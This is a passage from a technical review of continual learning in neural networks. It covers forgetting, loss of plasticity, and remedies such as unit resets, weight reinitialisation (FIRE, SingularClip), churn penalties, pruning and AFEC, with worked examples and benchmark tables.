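where p(θ) is the original prior and each w_j is 0 or 1. If every w_j is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian learning. Letting the weights shrink with age instead gives exponential forgetting. The method picks the combination under which the new batch is most probable, minus a penalty for straying far from the original prior, which limits overfitting when the new batch is small. In the example, the first articles to mention Astana in 2022 would bring those from 2018 back into use and set aside those from 2021. With 20 stored batches there are over a million combinations, so Nassar and colleagues use a greedy search.

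One test used a simulated cart that had to swing a pole upright while gravity changed between three values. The first time it encountered each value, the method learned from scratch, like ordinary Bayesian learning restarted after each change. When a value returned, the method used one new trial to find the relevant old trials and quickly recovered its earlier performance, while the restarted learner had to learn again. In a second version, the agent had no warning of the changes. A method that detected them and discarded everything had a large dip in reward each time, even when gravity returned to an earlier value.

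Selective recall can also help a small model when new conditions are similar to old ones but not identical. Nassar and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 32 different angles and stored each set separately. Given ten labelled examples at a new angle, a simple linear classifier scored 71.8% when it trained on the sets the method selected and 55% when it trained on all of them. A larger network could probably learn every rotation at once and would gain less from the selection.

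However, the learner must store all its data, which defeats one purpose of continual learning. Nassar and colleagues also tested only models with exact formulas for the posterior, which deep networks lack. Dark Experience Replay and similar methods store old examples too, but they sample them at random, regardless of whether they fit present conditions.

### Forgetting as inconsistency

So far, forgetting has meant giving old evidence less weight. *Forgetting is Everywhere* uses a narrower definition that separates lost information from justified updates. In its test, a learner trains on data generated from its own predictions, and the resulting predictions are averaged over many repetitions. The generated data contain no new information, so a learner that loses no information should make the same predictions on average as it did before. Any difference between the original and averaged predictions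 measures the learner's propensity to forget.

The learner whose belief is equivalent to nine heads and one tail predicts heads with a probability of 0.9, so each flip it imagines adds 0.9 heads on average. After an exact Bayesian update on one imagined flip, its average prediction is still (9 + 0.9)/11 = 0.9. If the learner first moves its counts a fifth of the way back to a prior of one head and one tail, they become 7.4 and 1, and the average prediction after the update falls to (7.4 + 0.9)/9.4, or about 0.88. The learner has become less sure that the coin favours heads without any evidence for the change.

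*Forgetting is Everywhere* proves that exact Bayesian learners never forget in this sense, even when their model of the world is wrong. The learner that needed 900 measurements to recover from a jump therefore has zero propensity to forget, so a low value does not mean that a learner adapts well. Discounting old data need not count as forgetting. If a learner's model includes the drift and the learner updates exactly, its predictions stay consistent on average, even though old observations count for less and less. Under the definition, discounting is forgetting when the discounting rule departs from the learner's own predictions, as in the coin example.

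Neural networks trained by gradient descent showed some forgetting by this measure in every setting, even when the data distribution stayed fixed. In a regression task, the researchers varied the momentum (how far each update continues in the direction of earlier ones) and the size of the network. They compared the average propensity to forget with how fast training loss fell. The most efficient networks forgot a moderate amount. Training was slow with too little forgetting and became unstable with too much.

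This fits the U-shaped curves in the drift examples, but the cause is different. The regression data did not change, but an approximate learner still has to overwrite some of its poor early guesses to improve. The experiment doesn't show that adding forgetting would speed up a given network, since momentum and size affect training in many ways at once. The efficiency measure also reflects only how quickly the training loss fell, not how well the network did on new examples.

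## Restoring the ability to learn with resets and output penalties

Giving old evidence less weight helps only if the network can still learn from new evidence. After long training on changing data, many networks learn poorly even when no term in the loss preserves what they learned earlier. The usual treatments for this loss of plasticity are to reset parts of the network or pull its weights back towards random values. Both are forms of deliberate forgetting, but they aim to make the weights trainable again, not to remove specific knowledge.

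### What goes wrong inside the network

Most networks in these experiments use ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the bias so low that the total is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. The gradients for its incoming weights are then also zero, so gradient descent cannot revive it directly. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that in two standard reinforcement learning agents, only a tiny fraction of units still produced nonzero output after long training in a changing environment.

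Weights also tend to grow. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, so tripling the weights before such a layer leaves the output the same. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) explains that this tripling also shrinks the gradient to a third of its size. With the same learning rate, each update is then a ninth as large relative to the weights, and learning slows.

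Another symptom is a fall in the rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Two units that always respond in proportion to each other count as one. If two inputs end up with the same features, the final layer must give them the same output, even if the new task requires different ones.

Some researchers describe the problem in terms of the curvature of the loss. Some say the loss becomes flat in more and more directions, so gradient descent has fewer useful ways to move, while others say it becomes too sharp. Both can be true of the same network. For example, with the loss ½(100x² + 0.0001y²), gradient descent is unstable along x unless the learning rate is below 0.02, and at that rate y shrinks by only 0.0002% per update.

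Kastner and colleagues propose another cause. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The learning signal passes backwards through the same matrix, so a direction with a singular value of 0.01 passes on 1% of its signal. In their experiments, the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values grew roughly exponentially in every layer but the last. This does little harm while the task stays the same, because the signal keeps passing through directions with large singular values, but learning a new task may require directions with small ones.

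To test for cause and effect, they created networks with a chosen number of strong directions and made all the others 100,000 times weaker. Networks with fewer strong directions took longer to fit a set of handwritten digits. For a two-layer linear network, they proved a milder effect, in which the lower bound on learning time grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the strengths of the strong and weak directions. Making that ratio 1,000 times larger therefore adds only a fixed amount to the bound.

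### Which causes are disputed

Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, say the exact cause of plasticity loss is unclear. They cite earlier work showing that, for each of the usual symptoms, there is an experiment in which its correlation with plasticity loss reverses.

Researchers disagree most openly about weight growth. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that methods which keep weights small often preserve plasticity. But Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, compared eight methods on one image benchmark and found that networks with more inactive units had smaller weights (a rank correlation of −0.95). Small weights can be a symptom of damage because, as Robine and colleagues point out, an inactive unit receives no gradient, so weight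 decay shrinks its weights unopposed.

The evidence on rank is also mixed. On one of Robine and colleagues' two benchmarks, the effective rank was 92 for plain training and between 257 and 333 for the methods built on normalisation and weight decay. On the other benchmark, effective rank did not separate good methods from bad ones.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a high rank does not guarantee that a network can learn. For example, suppose a network outputs 0 for each of 100 inputs, which is correct for 98 of them. The other two need outputs of 1 and −1, but no unit responds to either. The features can have a rank of 98, yet every gradient is zero.

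They also tested whether such measures could predict which of two saved networks would learn a new task better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 67% | 35% |
| Effective rank of the features | 70% | 86% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73% | 82% |
| Optimisation readiness | 99% | 91% |

On Permuted MNIST, networks with more active units usually learned less well. Wang and colleagues' own measure, optimisation readiness, combines the size of the gradient on the new task with its consistency across batches. It predicts well because it is calculated directly on the task to be learned, but this means it needs labelled data from that task. The tested networks were also very small.

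### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues proposed a method that keeps replacing a few little-used units throughout training. Continual backpropagation adds the following steps to each ordinary update:

1. For every hidden unit, multiply the size of its activation by the summed sizes of its outgoing weights. Keep a running average of the result, with 99% of the old average and 1% of the new value. This is the unit's utility.
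2. Set aside the units that are younger than the maturity threshold, which is a minimum number of updates since the unit last started afresh.
3. Among the rest, select a tiny fraction of each layer with the lowest utility.
4. Give the selected units new random incoming weights, set their outgoing weights to zero, and start counting their age again.

A unit with an average activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights whose absolute values sum to 2 has a utility of 1. If its average activation falls to 0.01, its utility falls to 0.02. Removing it then changes the network's output very little. Its replacement starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it adds nothing to the output at first. If the new unit fires on inputs where the network makes errors, training will give it nonzero outgoing weights.

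The maturity threshold is necessary because a new unit starts with zero utility. Without it, the algorithm would keep replacing the newest units before they could learn anything. Robine and colleagues used a threshold of 100 updates on one benchmark and 1,000 on another. On the first, the replacement rate was 0.0003 per update, or about one replacement every 33 updates in a layer with 100 mature units.

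The main demonstration in 2024 used Continual ImageNet, a long sequence of tasks in which a network must distinguish two classes of photograph, then two others, and so on. The tasks do not get harder, so a fall in accuracy means the network is learning less well. With ordinary training, accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was close to or below that of a linear network, whatever the learning rate. Continual backpropagation kept its accuracy and did best of the methods tested.

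Dohare and colleagues go too far in concluding that lasting plasticity requires a random component that gradient descent lacks. In their own experiments, a network trained with a penalty on large weights and no added randomness also kept improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Robine and colleagues later matched continual backpropagation on this benchmark using only a normalisation layer and weight decay (88.8% for both). Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse, so its effect evidently depends on the network and the tuning.

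### Other ways to choose what to reset

Dormant-unit resetting, often called ReDo, scores each unit by its average activity relative to the average for its layer, without using its outgoing weights. At fixed intervals, the algorithm resets every unit whose score is below a threshold.

Farias and Jozefiak argue that one reset threshold cannot suit all units. If a unit normally fires on half of all inputs, seven silent inputs in a row have a probability below 1%, so something has probably gone wrong. For a unit that normally fires on one input in a hundred, equally strong evidence takes about 460 silent inputs. A shared threshold of 100 would delay resetting the first unit needlessly, while the second has a 37% chance of staying silent that long even when it is working normally. Their self-normalised resets therefore compare each unit's current silence with its own past gaps between firings.

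They prove that this rule is optimal for a simplified model of unit death. They also show that, when an adversary chooses the targets, gradient descent on a single ReLU unit can fail to learn even with a penalty on large weights, while gradient descent with ideally timed resets learns. In their experiments, self-normalised resets did better than rival methods on image tasks and a small language task, and depended less on tuning.

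Resets can also do damage. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that replacing a whole unit at once changes the inputs to the next layer abruptly, which can destabilise reinforcement learning. An agent's mistakes affect the data it collects, so a short disturbance can grow. Their alternative is

incoming weights ← (1 − r) · incoming weights + r · random weights,

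outgoing weights ← (1 − r) · outgoing weights.

A full reset has r = 1. McCutcheon and colleagues keep r below a chosen maximum and lower it for units that receive larger gradients than the rest of their layer. In their main test, a simulated ant had to keep walking for 400 million steps while the ground's friction changed. Only their method avoided lasting collapse in all 15 runs. On a sequence of small Atari-like games, partial resets reached a final score of 52, compared with 6 for continual backpropagation and 2 for plain training. The score of 52 has a wide spread and comes from five runs, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

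### Unused units and outdated knowledge

A unit with a low utility score has contributed little recently, but what it stores may still be up to date.

Suppose a language model learned English and Finnish, and now trains on English alone. Units that respond only to Finnish become inactive. The running average in continual backpropagation gives activity from more than 700 updates ago less than 0.1% of the weight, so these units soon look useless and become candidates for replacement. Self-normalised resets would treat them the same way once they had been inactive for long enough, even though what they learned about Finnish is still correct.

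A reset rule of this kind may assign high utility to the units behind an outdated answer. If people often ask for the capital of Kazakhstan, the units that favour "Nur-Sultan" fire often and have large outgoing weights, so their utility stays high until ordinary training on the new answer reduces it. The rule frees units for new learning, but another method is needed to identify which answers the network should stop giving.

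The most common benchmarks cannot reveal forgetting. Continual ImageNet never tests old tasks. Dohare and colleagues' other image test adds the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, and they kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not confuse the result. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that reducing the loss of plasticity does not necessarily prevent forgetting. It replaced each ReLU with two, one receiving the unit's input and the other its negative, so that one of them is almost always active. The agents then lost less plasticity but still forgot what they had learned earlier.

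### Pulling the whole network back

Another approach moves all the weights a little. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) introduced L2 Init, which Galashov and colleagues compared with Soft Resets. L2 Init penalises distance from the initial weights. The penalty resembles EWC's, but its reference point is an untrained network. The current task's gradient counteracts the pull on weights that the task uses, while weights used only for old tasks drift back towards their initial values. The penalty therefore preferentially erases learning that the current data do not use. Shrink and Perturb, a related method, scales all the weights down and adds a little noise.

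The table gives final accuracies from Robine and colleagues. For Continual ImageNet, they tested the network only on the current task. For CIFAR-100, they tested it on all the classes introduced so far, and it continued to train on all of them.

| Method | Continual ImageNet | CIFAR-100, classes added in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| Dormant-unit resets | 81.7% | 72.7% |
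| Shrink and Perturb | 88.3% | 75.5% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8% | 76.7% |
| L2 Init | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| Fresh network at every stage | – | 76.6% |

Resetting dormant units did worse than plain training on CIFAR-100 and left more units dormant at the end (62% against 50%), so a reset does not guarantee that a unit stays active. L2 Init and continual backpropagation did at least as well as retraining from scratch each time, so they avoided the loss of plasticity but gained little from earlier training.

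Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that several remedies for plasticity loss from other settings failed in on-policy reinforcement learning and sometimes did worse than no remedy. Only a class of methods they call "regenerative" helped consistently, from simple grid worlds to the game Montezuma's Revenge.

### Reinitialisation as a constrained problem

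Shrink and Perturb leaves the developer to guess how far to move the weights. *FIRE*, from February 2026, turns this into an optimisation problem. Between one data set and the next, it replaces each weight matrix W with the matrix V that solves

minimise ‖W − V‖², subject to VᵀV = I.

The constraint makes all the singular values equal to 1, so no direction is weak. The objective keeps the new weights as close as possible to the old ones. The exact solution is V = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), which keeps the learned directions in W but discards their original singular values.

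Computing this exactly is slow for large networks, so the method divides W by its overall size and then repeats X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. Each repetition changes a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.8 becomes 0.94 and then 0.995. The experiments use five repetitions, which raise a value of 0.1 to only 0.66, so matrices with very uneven singular values become more even but not perfectly so. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time.

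In image tests where the data grew in ten stages, a full reset made accuracy drop sharply before it recovered. *FIRE* caused little or no drop and usually ended with the best accuracy, although a method that uses the data to decide how far to shrink each weight did better in one test with a vision transformer. Continual backpropagation, dormant-unit resets and self-normalised resets all did poorly. The result for continual backpropagation conflicts with its good results in the table above, but the networks and schedules differ too much to say why.

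The paper also tested a language model with about 100 million parameters, trained first on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web text. *FIRE* gave a lower loss than plain training or Shrink and Perturb, even after a very long first stage. A full reset did worse than plain training because it erased useful knowledge of language. In reinforcement learning, *FIRE* beat Shrink and Perturb on all three Atari games, but a full reset was competitive on two of them.

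All these tests let the network train on the old data again, so they provide little evidence about retention when the old data are gone, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also measures stability as a distance between weights. Raising a singular value from 0.1 to 1 makes the layer ten times more sensitive in that direction, but whether this harms an old ability depends on whether the old inputs have a component in that direction.

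SingularClip makes a smaller change. Kastner and colleagues raise singular values below 1/c to 1/c, lower those above c to c, and leave the rest unchanged. For a matrix with singular values of 3 and 0.1, *FIRE*'s exact solution sets both to 1, a squared change of 4.81. SingularClip with c = 2 sets them to 2 and 0.5, a squared change of 1.16. With c = 1, it gives the same result as the exact solution. SingularClip outperformed full resets and five other methods on five image benchmarks, with the largest gains over resets on tasks that were too hard to learn from scratch in the time allowed. Kastner and colleagues did not compare it with *FIRE*, so we don't know which method is the better compromise.

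### Resetting embeddings during pretraining

Resets can also prepare a network for future changes. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) wanted a language model trained on English to adapt easily to other languages. Such a model has an embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and a much larger body that processes these numbers. An existing technique freezes the body and learns new embeddings for the new language. It works well when there is plenty of text in that language but fails when there is little.

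Chen and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random values every 1,000 updates during English pretraining, but did not reset the body. They also restarted the learning rate and the optimiser's running averages for the embeddings. The loss jumped after every reset and then recovered. Over 125,000 updates, the body was trained with about 125 sets of embeddings, so it could not rely on the details of any one set.

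They then trained embeddings for each new language on 5 million tokens of that language, and separately trained the body on a task in English. Combining the two parts gave a model that could attempt the task in the new language without any examples of the task in that language.

| Test | New languages, standard | New languages, with resets | English, standard | English, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
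| Inference between sentences (XNLI) | 53.3 | 62.7 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering (MLQA) | 34.3 | 43.4 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | 36.1 | 49.0 | – | – |

English scores fell by at most one point, while scores in other languages rose by 9 to 13 points on average. Languages unlike English gained the most. Thai rose from 35.3 to 59.7 on the inference test, where guessing scores about 33, but Vietnamese fell from 65.8 to 62.8. The model also adapted faster, reaching 57.8 on that test after 5,000 updates, when the standard model was at 37.2.

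The resets worked because Chen and colleagues applied them to the embeddings, whose contents were expendable. Embeddings hold mostly language-specific information, and each language can keep its own set. The results come from a small 12-layer model and only 5 million tokens per language. With far more text, the standard model also adapted well, so the advantage of resetting would probably shrink.

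### Output penalties that protect plasticity

An output penalty usually adds stability, but it can also preserve a network's ability to learn without preserving particular answers. This is possible when the reference model holds no old answers or changes along with the network. The penalty's effect also depends on the anchor inputs.

Kastner and colleagues cite a method of the first kind from *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022). It adds several linear outputs to the features and penalises any change in these outputs from their values in the untrained network. Those values are arbitrary but differ between inputs, so the features must stay varied enough to reproduce them.

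Suppose an extra output was originally 2 for one input and −1 for another. If training makes the features of the two inputs identical, every linear output must give both the same value. The shared value that minimises the penalty is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 2.25 on each input and a total penalty of 4.5. If the features stay distinct, the penalty can be zero while the main output takes any two values the task requires. The penalty therefore discourages a loss of rank without constraining the main output, but it uses some of the network's capacity to reproduce arbitrary outputs.

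The other kind of penalty targets churn, which is the unintended change in outputs on inputs outside the current batch. Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features φ. If the output for an input x is too low by e, one gradient step with learning rate η raises the output for another input x′ by

η · e · φ(x)·φ(x′).

The product is zero when the two sets of features have nothing in common, so x′ does not move. When the sets are identical, x′ moves exactly as much as x.

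Churn of this kind slows down learning to distinguish between inputs. Suppose both feature vectors have length 1 and the two outputs need to move equally far in opposite directions. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no overlap, four updates on both inputs cut the error to less than a tenth of its starting value. With an overlap of 0.9, each input's update mostly undoes the other's, and the same progress takes 45 updates. In a full network, the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights takes the place of φ. The matrix of dot products between different inputs' gradients is the neural tangent kernel, and when its rank falls, more inputs interfere with each other.

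In reinforcement learning, churn leads to more churn because an agent often trains its estimate of future reward for one situation on its own estimates for later ones. An accidental change to one estimate then becomes an error in the training target for another. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes this as a compounding cycle between the agent's estimates and its behaviour. The paper's method reduced churn and improved learning in a range of environments.

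*Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) applies an output penalty to loss of plasticity. The penalty compares the network's outputs on a separate batch with its outputs just before the update. Because the reference is only one update old, small intended changes can add up to any new answer over time. In the example with an overlap of 0.9, the network can lower the penalty by making the two sets of features more distinct, which also speeds up learning. It can also do so by changing less at each update, in which case the gain would come from steadier training rather than restored plasticity. Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues prove that a high kernel rank, like a high feature rank, does not guarantee that a network can learn.

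### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the problem

Assigning new random labels or scrambling pixels in a new order is a more abrupt change than most real data undergo. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, give the example of the word "sick", which came to mean "cool" while keeping its older meaning. They tested whether abrupt changes account for part of the measured loss of plasticity.

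In one test, a four-layer network had to memorise random labels for MNIST images, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed abruptly, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. In another version, each label shifted gradually to equal probabilities for all ten digits and then to the new label. Accuracy stayed almost perfect with 50 steps between tasks but still declined with only two. A small language model that learned a series of ciphers showed the same pattern when the share of examples from the new cipher rose gradually.

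Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so gradient descent can follow them. They prove this for the case where each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the last, but real changes need not have this form.

The label experiment has another possible explanation. Halfway between tasks, every image has the same evenly spread target, so the network must unlearn its memorised answers before it learns new ones, which is a kind of deliberate forgetting. Mixing old and new examples has no such midpoint, so its success in the cipher test is better evidence that gradual change helps.

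Liu and Mou's results are a good reason to distrust the size of the losses in learning ability on standard supervised benchmarks. But reinforcement learning can cause such losses even when the environment doesn't change, because the agent's data changes as its behaviour changes. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

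Whether resets or SingularClip help also depends on how many updates the agent makes per step of experience. Kastner and colleagues found that a plain agent did better than agents with either intervention at one update per step, but that both interventions scaled much better than plain training at four or eight. A developer should therefore check that a network has lost plasticity before resetting it.

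### Keeping units active without resets

Robine and colleagues try to prevent the damage by controlling each unit's firing rate, which is the share of inputs for which it is active. A unit that never fires is dead, while one that always fires only passes its inputs on linearly. A reset rule that checks only for dead units misses the ones that are always active. Whether a unit is on or off carries one bit of information if it fires half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it fires 99% of the time.

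Load balancing adds an adjustable offset to each unit's input. After every batch, it raises the offset by 0.001 if the unit's average firing rate is below 49% and lowers it by 0.001 if the rate is above 51%. The unit keeps its learned weights. On Continual ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 88.8% to 89.8%, compared with 89.3% for continual backpropagation on the same network. On CIFAR-100, it reached 78.0%, 1.4 points better than a network trained from scratch at each stage, so earlier training was now an advantage. On six Atari games, load balancing scored best in four and tied for best in two.

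The gains are small but reliable, because every method was tested on the same sequences of tasks. The theory behind the 50% target is less certain. The network with the best result on Continual ImageNet, 91.2%, used weight decay and a normalisation layer with no adjustable scale or shift. Its firing rates were spread from 0% to 100%, and forcing them all to 50% lowered its accuracy by half a point.

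## Removing old parts while protecting the rest

A reset rule chooses units by their activity, and a penalty on change protects whatever it covers. Neither separates knowledge that is still wanted from knowledge that is not. To do both jobs, a learner must treat its parts differently, and Ling and Bohn (2019), in *A Conceptual Framework for Lifelong Learning*, write this as a single formula:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ b_i (θ_i − target_i)².

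The target for each weight is either its old value or zero, and b_i sets how strongly the penalty holds the weight there. A large b_i either freezes the weight at its old value or removes it by holding it at zero. When b_i is zero, the weight is free to change for the new task. The formula doesn't specify how to choose each weight's target, which is the hard part.

### Packing tasks into one network

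Pruning methods set to zero the weights that the old task does not need. *PackNet* (2017) trains a network on one task, prunes part of it, freezes the remaining weights and trains the freed ones on the next task. It keeps a mask for each task that records which weights the task uses. When the network runs an old task, the mask switches off all weights trained later, so later training cannot change the old answers. The paper reports minimal loss of performance on earlier tasks and accuracies comparable to those of separate networks, even with compact image classifiers.

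Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, free whole units instead of single weights. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Train on the task with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero.
2. Measure each unit's average activity on the task's data, and count the units above a threshold as active.
3. Set every weight that leads from an inactive unit to an active one to zero, and keep it there.
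4. Freeze the weights between active units.
5. Give the weights that lead into inactive units new random values, and train the next task on those alone.

Active units then receive signals only from other active units, so changes elsewhere in the network cannot alter what they compute. New units can still take input from old ones, so a new task can reuse old features.

Suppose two neighbouring layers have ten units each, and the first task uses six in each layer. Of the 100 weights between the layers, 36 connect active units, 24 lead from inactive units to active ones, and 40 lead into inactive units. The second task can train only those 40. If the second task uses two more units in each layer, the third can train only 20 weights.

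On ten tasks of Permuted MNIST, the method averaged 98.42% accuracy, compared with 98.48% for training on each task separately and 97.0% for EWC. The ten tasks used 18% of the units in the first hidden layer and 40% in the second. The network could learn about 25 such tasks before the second layer was full. Each unit in that layer serves only one task, so using the network requires knowing which task an image belongs to.

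### Why the network fills up

Freezing guarantees that training on later tasks causes no forgetting, but it permanently ties up units for each task. To use fewer units per task, Golkar and colleagues accept a small loss of accuracy when they prune, which they call "graceful forgetting". They choose the sparsest network whose validation accuracy is within a set margin of the best network's. A wider margin lowers accuracy on the current task but leaves more units for later ones.

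They tested two margins on Split CIFAR with a narrow network. With a margin of 1%, the network ran out of capacity after the fourth of six tasks, and its accuracy on the remaining tasks fell sharply. With 2%, it had capacity until the last task and stayed accurate throughout. A third version used a margin of 4% and then briefly retrained the surviving weights. This recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on the first task and improved the other tasks too. Much of the harm from pruning therefore came from not retraining afterwards.

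Layers fill at different rates. In a much wider network, the first layer added new features only for the first two tasks, while the fourth was still adding them for the last task. The last hidden layer was more than 85% full by the eighth task, and accuracy on new tasks then fell below that of networks trained separately. Making the later layers wider can postpone this, but a fixed-size network that keeps every old task will eventually fill.

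### Redundant weights and obsolete ones

Pruning redundant weights barely reduces accuracy on old tasks. Suppose an output is 3h₁ + 3h₂, and the units h₁ and h₂ always respond identically. Removing h₂ and doubling the weight on h₁ gives 6h₁, which leaves the output unchanged for every input. If h₁ instead responds only to English and h₂ only to Finnish, removing h₂ frees the same capacity but destroys the network's ability to process Finnish.

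The accuracy margin steers the algorithm towards the first kind of weight, because any network that loses much old accuracy is rejected. Units used for an obsolete task would be kept. For example, the units that produce "Nur-Sultan" as the capital of Kazakhstan are active on the old data, and removing them lowers the score on an old test set, so the algorithm would freeze them. The network could learn "Astana" with other units in a later task, but it would then hold both names and need a way to select which set of units to use.

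A method that removes what an obsolete task needs must allow a large loss on that task while protecting the others. A person or a rule must also identify which task is obsolete.

### Dropping the earliest tasks

Li and Zeng (2023), in *Complementary Learning Subnetworks for Parameter-Efficient Class-Incremental Learning*, tested what happens to the remaining tasks when a classifier gives up its earliest ones. Their system turns each image into a set of features and then classifies it with a weighted sum, whose best weights follow from a formula without gradient descent. For each task t, the system stores the best classifier for that task alone, Ω_t. It then computes a combined classifier Ω that minimises

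error on the newest task + Σ λ_t F_t (Ω − Ω_t)² + a small penalty on moving from the previous combined classifier.

F_t contains importances like those in EWC. Each old task has its own term, so a developer can drop a task by setting its λ_t close to zero without changing the terms for the others.

The experiments split each data set into five tasks and tested the classifier on all classes at once. The table gives the final average on tasks 3 to 5, calculated from the paper's separate scores.

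| Data set | All tasks kept | Tasks 1 and 2 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 2 classes per task | 96.22% | 96.65% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes per task | 80.13% | 82.28% |

Li and Zeng report larger improvements, such as a rise from 91.05% to 96.65% on FashionMNIST. But the first figure covers all five tasks, while the second excludes the two that the classifier dropped, including one on which it had performed poorly. On the three remaining tasks, the gain is less than half a percentage point. Shuffling the task order changed average accuracy by about as much, so only the gain on CIFAR-100 looks meaningful.

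Even that gain may come from an easier test rather than from freed capacity. A classifier that has dropped 40 of its 100 classes probably stops confusing the other 60 with them. On FashionMNIST, dropping task 1 alone raised accuracy on task 2 from 78.0% to 90.7% but left the average on the other three tasks almost unchanged, which fits this explanation if the first two tasks contained similar garments. Keeping all the parameters but excluding the dropped classes from the possible answers would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer options.

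The system also drops the oldest tasks first, whether or not they are obsolete. Li and Zeng call this a simplification and describe their study of forgetting as preliminary.

### Active forgetting in AFEC

A network can also loosen its hold on an old task without giving it up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *AFEC*, start from the observation that old knowledge sometimes makes a new task harder to learn. Protecting that knowledge precisely then makes matters worse. For an old task A and a new task B, they train the network on

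L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_A,i (θ_i − θ_A,i)² + (λ_e/2) Σ F_e,i (θ_i − θ_e,i)².

The first term is the ordinary loss on task B. The second is EWC's penalty, which protects the weights from task A.

The third term needs a second copy of the network, with weights θ_e and importances F_e. Before training the main network, the algorithm trains this copy on task B alone, with no penalty tying it to task A. The term pulls the main network towards the copy, most strongly in the weights that matter for B. The algorithm then discards the copy, so memory does not grow with the number of tasks.

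A forgetting rate β between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two penalties. In Bayesian terms, the method replaces the belief formed from task A with

p(θ | A)^(1−β) · p(θ)^β, rescaled to sum to 1,

where p(θ) is the prior. Like the forgetting factors described earlier, this discounts old evidence, but it also gives the prior the weight that the old evidence loses. Combining this belief with the data for task B gives a target whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

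ln p(B | θ) + (1 − β) ln p(θ | A) + β ln p(θ).

By Bayes' rule, ln p(θ) equals ln p(θ | B) − ln p(B | θ) plus a constant. Substituting this and dividing by 1 − β gives

ln p(B | θ) + ln p(θ | A) + [β/(1 − β)] ln p(θ | B).

If the last two beliefs are approximated by bell curves, they become the two penalties, so λ_e is proportional to β/(1 − β). At β = 0 the third term vanishes, leaving EWC. The ratio β/(1 − β) is 1 at β = 0.5 and 4 at β = 0.8. In practice, the researchers try several values and keep the best.

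A network with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the weight was 0 after task A and task B is best served by 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)². If the old penalty has a strength of 3 and the copy has reached 1 with an importance of 1, the minimum is at

θ = (1 + λ_e)/(1 + λ_e + 3).

The weight moves to 0.25 under EWC, to 0.4 with λ_e = 1 and to 0.63 with λ_e = 4. In this simple case, the third term has the same effect as dividing the old penalty by 1 + λ_e. A real network has many possible solutions for task B, and the copy may find one that the main network would not reach from its old weights.

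The table gives final average accuracies when the network knows which task each image belongs to.

| Sequence of tasks | Fine-tuning | EWC | AFEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, tasks grouped by theme | 28.4% | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, random tasks | 33.5% | 69.2% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 37.8% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| Bird species, pretrained network | 78.1% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| Bird species, from scratch | 39.8% | 42.3% | 43.1% |
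| 100 ImageNet classes | 44.8% | 73.8% | 75.5% |

AFEC beat EWC in every comparison, by 0.8 to 3.5 points. Adding the third term to synaptic intelligence and two other weight penalties also improved their results. On the CIFAR-100 sequences, backward transfer was about the same as with EWC, and the gain came from learning each new task better.

Old knowledge can make new tasks harder to learn. On three sequences of eight Atari games, agents that started each game with weights from earlier games scored 31% to 54% lower than agents that started from random weights. Adding the third term to EWC raised the average score on new games by 28% to 51%.

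None of these experiments requires a network to give up an answer. The closest set required the network to arrange the ten CIFAR-10 classes around a circle, then arrange them again in a different order. With one network design, AFEC averaged 86% over the two arrangements, compared with 82% for EWC. Because the arrangements contradict each other, a network can score this high only if it has some indication of which one to use. Both arrangements remained correct and counted towards the score. "Active forgetting" therefore describes how the method weakens old constraints, and the method scores better on these tests when it keeps more of its old accuracy.

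### The 2023 extension and its ablations

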